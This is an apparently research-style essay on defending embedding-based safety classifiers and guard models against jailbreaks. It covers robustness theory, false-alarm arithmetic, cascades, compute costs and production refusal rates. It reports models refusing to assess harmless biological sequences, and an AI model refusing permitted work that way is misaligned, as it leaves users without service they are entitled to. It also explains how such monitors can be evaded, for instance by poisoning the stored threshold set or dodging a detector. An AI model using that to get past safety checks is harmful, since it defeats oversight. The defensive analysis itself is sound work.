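The attacker can shift every number by 2η. This shift makes the weak numbers look as if they came from the other label, but it is too small to change the sign of the first number. A classifier that uses only the first number is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack.

To exceed 95% accuracy on clean inputs, a classifier has to follow the weak numbers when they conflict with the first number, which happens in 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of those conflicts, so it follows the weak numbers in at least four-fifths of them. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like conflicts. The classifier still follows the weak numbers at least four-fifths of the time, but they are now wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. In general, if the first number is right with probability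 p and the classifier's clean error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p).

This attacker is very strong, because its shifts to the weak numbers have a combined length of 2η√d = 6, the full distance between the two class averages. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such inputs aren't proper adversarial examples under its definition, but accepts that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because a harmful request with a suffix is still harmful wherever its embedding lands.

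Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every harmful embedding is at least 2r from every harmless one, and a classifier gives each vector the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves a harmful embedding by less than r, it stays within r of its starting point and more than r from every harmless embedding, so the classifier still labels it harmful. The same classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

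They found this kind of separation in four image collections, apart from a few duplicated or noisy images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, images from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, while attacks in such studies typically change each value by at most 0.031.

The robust classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained still lost accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the most robust of the standard methods gave 84.5% and 48.6%. They attribute the loss to the training methods, because the robust classifiers did much better on their training images than on new ones. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, on photographs of house numbers. It raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under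 attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

These measurements all come from images. Texts may be less well separated, because a harmful and a harmless request can have nearly the same wording. The proof shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and a small head on a fixed embedding may be too simple to match it.

A correction's effect on clean accuracy depends on whether the variation it removes is informative. A correction followed by a head is itself a classifier of the original embeddings, so it can't be more accurate on clean inputs than the best possible classifier of those embeddings. If a correction improves clean accuracy, the original head was less accurate than that best classifier, often because it had little training data. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues found that training image classifiers to resist attacks improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on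 handwritten digits, but reduced it with the full datasets.

Project-and-rescale (R2) removes a direction along which ordinary texts hardly differ, so it can improve both robustness and clean accuracy. In the constructed task, deleting the weak numbers would lower the best achievable clean accuracy from over 99% to 95%, which an operator who expects many attacks might accept. Strong noise blurs both informative and uninformative directions. A learned repair could raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on what it learns to cancel.

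### Why the published costs are not comparable

The table shows one result on ordinary inputs for each correction, from the studies by Liang and colleagues (R1), Ren and colleagues (R2 and whitening), Hase and colleagues (RESTA) and Lv and colleagues (Gamma-Guard).

| Correction | Result on ordinary inputs | Unit | Tested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract-and-rescale (R1) | Higher for all three heads | AUC | Small safety classifiers on sentence-t5-base |
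| Project-and-rescale (R2) | +0.13 to +0.76 | Percentage points of classification score | Four embedding models, general tasks |
| Whitening | −0.64 to −5.18 | Percentage points, average of all task types | Five embedding models, general tasks |
| RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.8 | 47.0 → 31.4 | Percentage of prompts whose instructions the answer follows | Vicuna-13B, a text generator |
| Gamma-Guard | 100 → 92 | Percentage of correct verdicts | Llama Guard 3, a guard model |

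These numbers don't support a ranking of the corrections because they measure different things. Lowering every score by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged but could sharply reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. The benchmark scores for R2 and whitening come mostly from tasks unrelated to safety. The RESTA result measures how well a chatbot follows detailed instructions, which a guard model never has to do.

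The measured loss in performance can differ widely between benchmarks, even for one method at one setting. At the noise level in the table, RESTA reduced the instruction-following score by a third but the AlpacaEval score, which rates general answer quality, by only 6%. Neither number predicts how many harmless prompts a guard with the same noise would block.

### A million prompts a day

Suppose an operator receives a million prompts a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful prompts and 999,000 harmless ones. If the classifier catches 90% of the harmful prompts, it raises 900 justified alarms, and the false positive rate determines how many false ones come with them:

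| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 3% | 29,970 | 3% |

At a false positive rate of 3%, 33 harmless users are blocked for every harmful prompt caught. An operator might tolerate this if an alarm only triggers a second check, but probably not if it ends the conversation.

The same arithmetic shows when a correction is worth having. Suppose a tenth of the harmful prompts carry an attack, and the correction catches 90 of these 100 that would otherwise get through. Each extra catch then comes with 11 extra false alarms if the correction raises the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, or 111 if it raises the rate by a full point.

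Accuracy hides all of this. A classifier that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate on this traffic. The 8 points that Llama Guard 3 lost with Gamma-Guard could also mean very different things, depending on the unreported split between false alarms and misses. Suppose that half of the 100 clean texts were harmful:

- If all eight errors were false alarms, the false positive rate is 8/50 = 16%. The operator would block about 160,000 harmless prompts a day and miss no harmful ones.
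- If all eight were misses, recall is 84%. The operator would miss 160 harmful prompts a day and block no harmless ones.

A test with 100 texts is also far too small to measure the false positive rates that matter here. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 100 harmless texts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, because a classifier with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

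### Fitting corrected embeddings to an existing head

A correction can cause many false alarms even when it removes nothing useful, because the head learned its weights from uncorrected embeddings. In the earlier invented example for R1 and R2, the part of the embedding that carries the meaning contributes 6 for a harmful prompt and 4 for a harmless one. Adding the constant of −5 gives totals of 1 and −1.

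R2 stretches that part from a length of 0.54 to 1, which raises the contributions to 11.1 and 7.4. With the old constant, the totals are 6.1 and 2.4. The harmless prompt now scores 0.92, so the classifier blocks it. The two prompts are farther apart than before, but both now score above the old threshold. The operator can retrain the head, reset the threshold or correct only the inputs that look suspicious.

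Retraining is the most thorough solution, and it takes little compute when the head is small. But it needs labelled texts, and the operator has to measure the new classifier's errors. If the training data include attacks, the head may also overfit to them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed a few examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many similar ones, and used them to update several defences. The performance of a logistic regression head on text embeddings dropped noticeably on new variants of the same strategies, while that of a fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 dropped much less. After the updates, all the defences refused more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

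Resetting the threshold requires only a stored set of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim did this after model updates, and Peng and colleagues did it after fine-tuning their guard, to keep its refusal rate the same. In the example above, raising the threshold on the total from 0 to about 4.3 separates the two prompts again.

A new threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, however. If the correction has mixed up the scores of harmful and harmless texts, the false positive rate will look normal while recall falls, and the operator will need harmful test prompts to notice. The stored set must also be large. With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a single prompt out of 1,000 determines the threshold. With 10,000 prompts, about ten lie above it, and chance typically puts the true rate between 0.07% and 0.13%. Shire and Kim's experiment with ten planted prompts shows that an attacker who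 can write to the stored set can disable the classifier.

Correcting only suspicious inputs leaves most ordinary texts unchanged. Suppose the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1% without correction and 8% with it, and a detector sends 5% of harmless prompts to be corrected. The overall rate is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%. For a million harmless prompts a day, that means about 5,000 false alarms instead of the 80,000 that would result from correcting every prompt. The real number would probably be higher, because harmless prompts that look suspicious are harder to classify than average.

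*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of arrangement, called a cascade, to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. That system used a first check that needed little computation to rule out most candidates, and ran the more demanding checks only on unclear cases.

The main risk is that the detector misses the attack, so the correction never runs. If the detector flags 60% of attacks and the correction then catches 90% of those, the system catches only 54% overall. A perplexity filter, for example, would trigger the correction for GCG suffixes but not for the more natural prompts that PAIR generates. An attacker may also want to trigger the correction if it would let through a harmful prompt that the ordinary classifier blocks. The operator can prevent this by blocking any text classified as harmful either with or without the correction, but this adds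 together the false alarms of both. Corrected texts also need their own threshold, and often their own classifier head, because their scores are on a different scale.

### Running costs

R2 takes about seven arithmetic operations for each number in the embedding, or roughly 2,700 for a text embedding of 384 numbers. The embedding model in Reflex-Guard has 33 million parameters, so it takes about 66 million operations per token, by the common estimate of two operations per parameter. R2 runs only once per text, so the computation it adds is negligible.

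The embedding repair in Gamma-Guard has 4.2 million weights and so needs about 8 million operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the guard itself. Lv and colleagues report that the whole system, including the attention correction, adds less than 2% to the running time.

Embedding smoothing takes much more computation, even though RESTA votes on only the first 20 tokens of the answer. For a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer, an ordinary chatbot processes 600 tokens. Ten noisy copies of the prompt, with 20 answer tokens each, add 1,200, which triples the total to 1,800.

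Stopping the vote early saves almost no computation in a guard like Llama Guard, because nearly all of its computation goes into reading the text. Ahmed and colleagues report that a check with Llama Guard 2 takes 255 milliseconds. Checking ten copies would take about two and a half seconds in sequence, or require ten times the hardware in parallel. If the safety policy comes before the text under review, the guard can process the policy once for all the copies. With a 400-token policy and a 100-token text, ten copies then require processing 1,400 tokens, compared with 500 for a single check, or 2.8 times the computation.

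### Refusals and overhead in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons perform on real traffic. In the final system, a linear probe reads the hidden states of the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. None of the systems in the table corrects embeddings.

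| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Refused production queries |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious traffic | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and classifier for suspicious traffic | 3.5% | 0.050% |

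The final system would refuse 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate may be lower than 0.05%.

Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the first generation. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The final system's advantage is its lower added computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of the main model's, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

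Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation, so an operator who guards against every kind of harm can't expect the same refusal rate. In the example with 1,000 harmful prompts a day, a classifier that blocks only 500 prompts a day must miss at least half of the harmful ones.

These figures are still a useful standard for judging how much compute a correction adds. A vector operation or a small module would hardly change an overhead of 1%. Smoothing with ten copies would be practical only in the second stage, and even there it would raise the overhead to nearly 10%, because the second classifier already accounts for almost all of the system's overhead.

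A system's refusal rate can also miss its target without any correction. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. An operator who resets a threshold after adding a correction should therefore check the refusal rate on live traffic too.

A low average false positive rate can still mean a high rate for particular users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives an extreme example, though it tested general-purpose models in a role similar to a guard model's. It asked them to screen 100 benign biological sequences and 100 that stood in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the benign sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and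 Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The published error rates exclude refused sequences, so those for Sonnet 5 cover only 106 of the 200. If an operator treated refusals as blocks, Sonnet 5's false positive rate would be at least 37%.

More harmless training data can reduce such errors without weakening the defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first generation, reports that adding synthetic texts on a written list of harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%. The classifier probably learned to recognise harmless queries better, which allowed a stricter threshold at the same refusal rate. In preliminary tests, adding topics that an earlier version had refused too often also reduced false alarms. An operator who retrains a head on corrected embeddings could do the same, starting with the harmless texts that the correction has pushed over the threshold.
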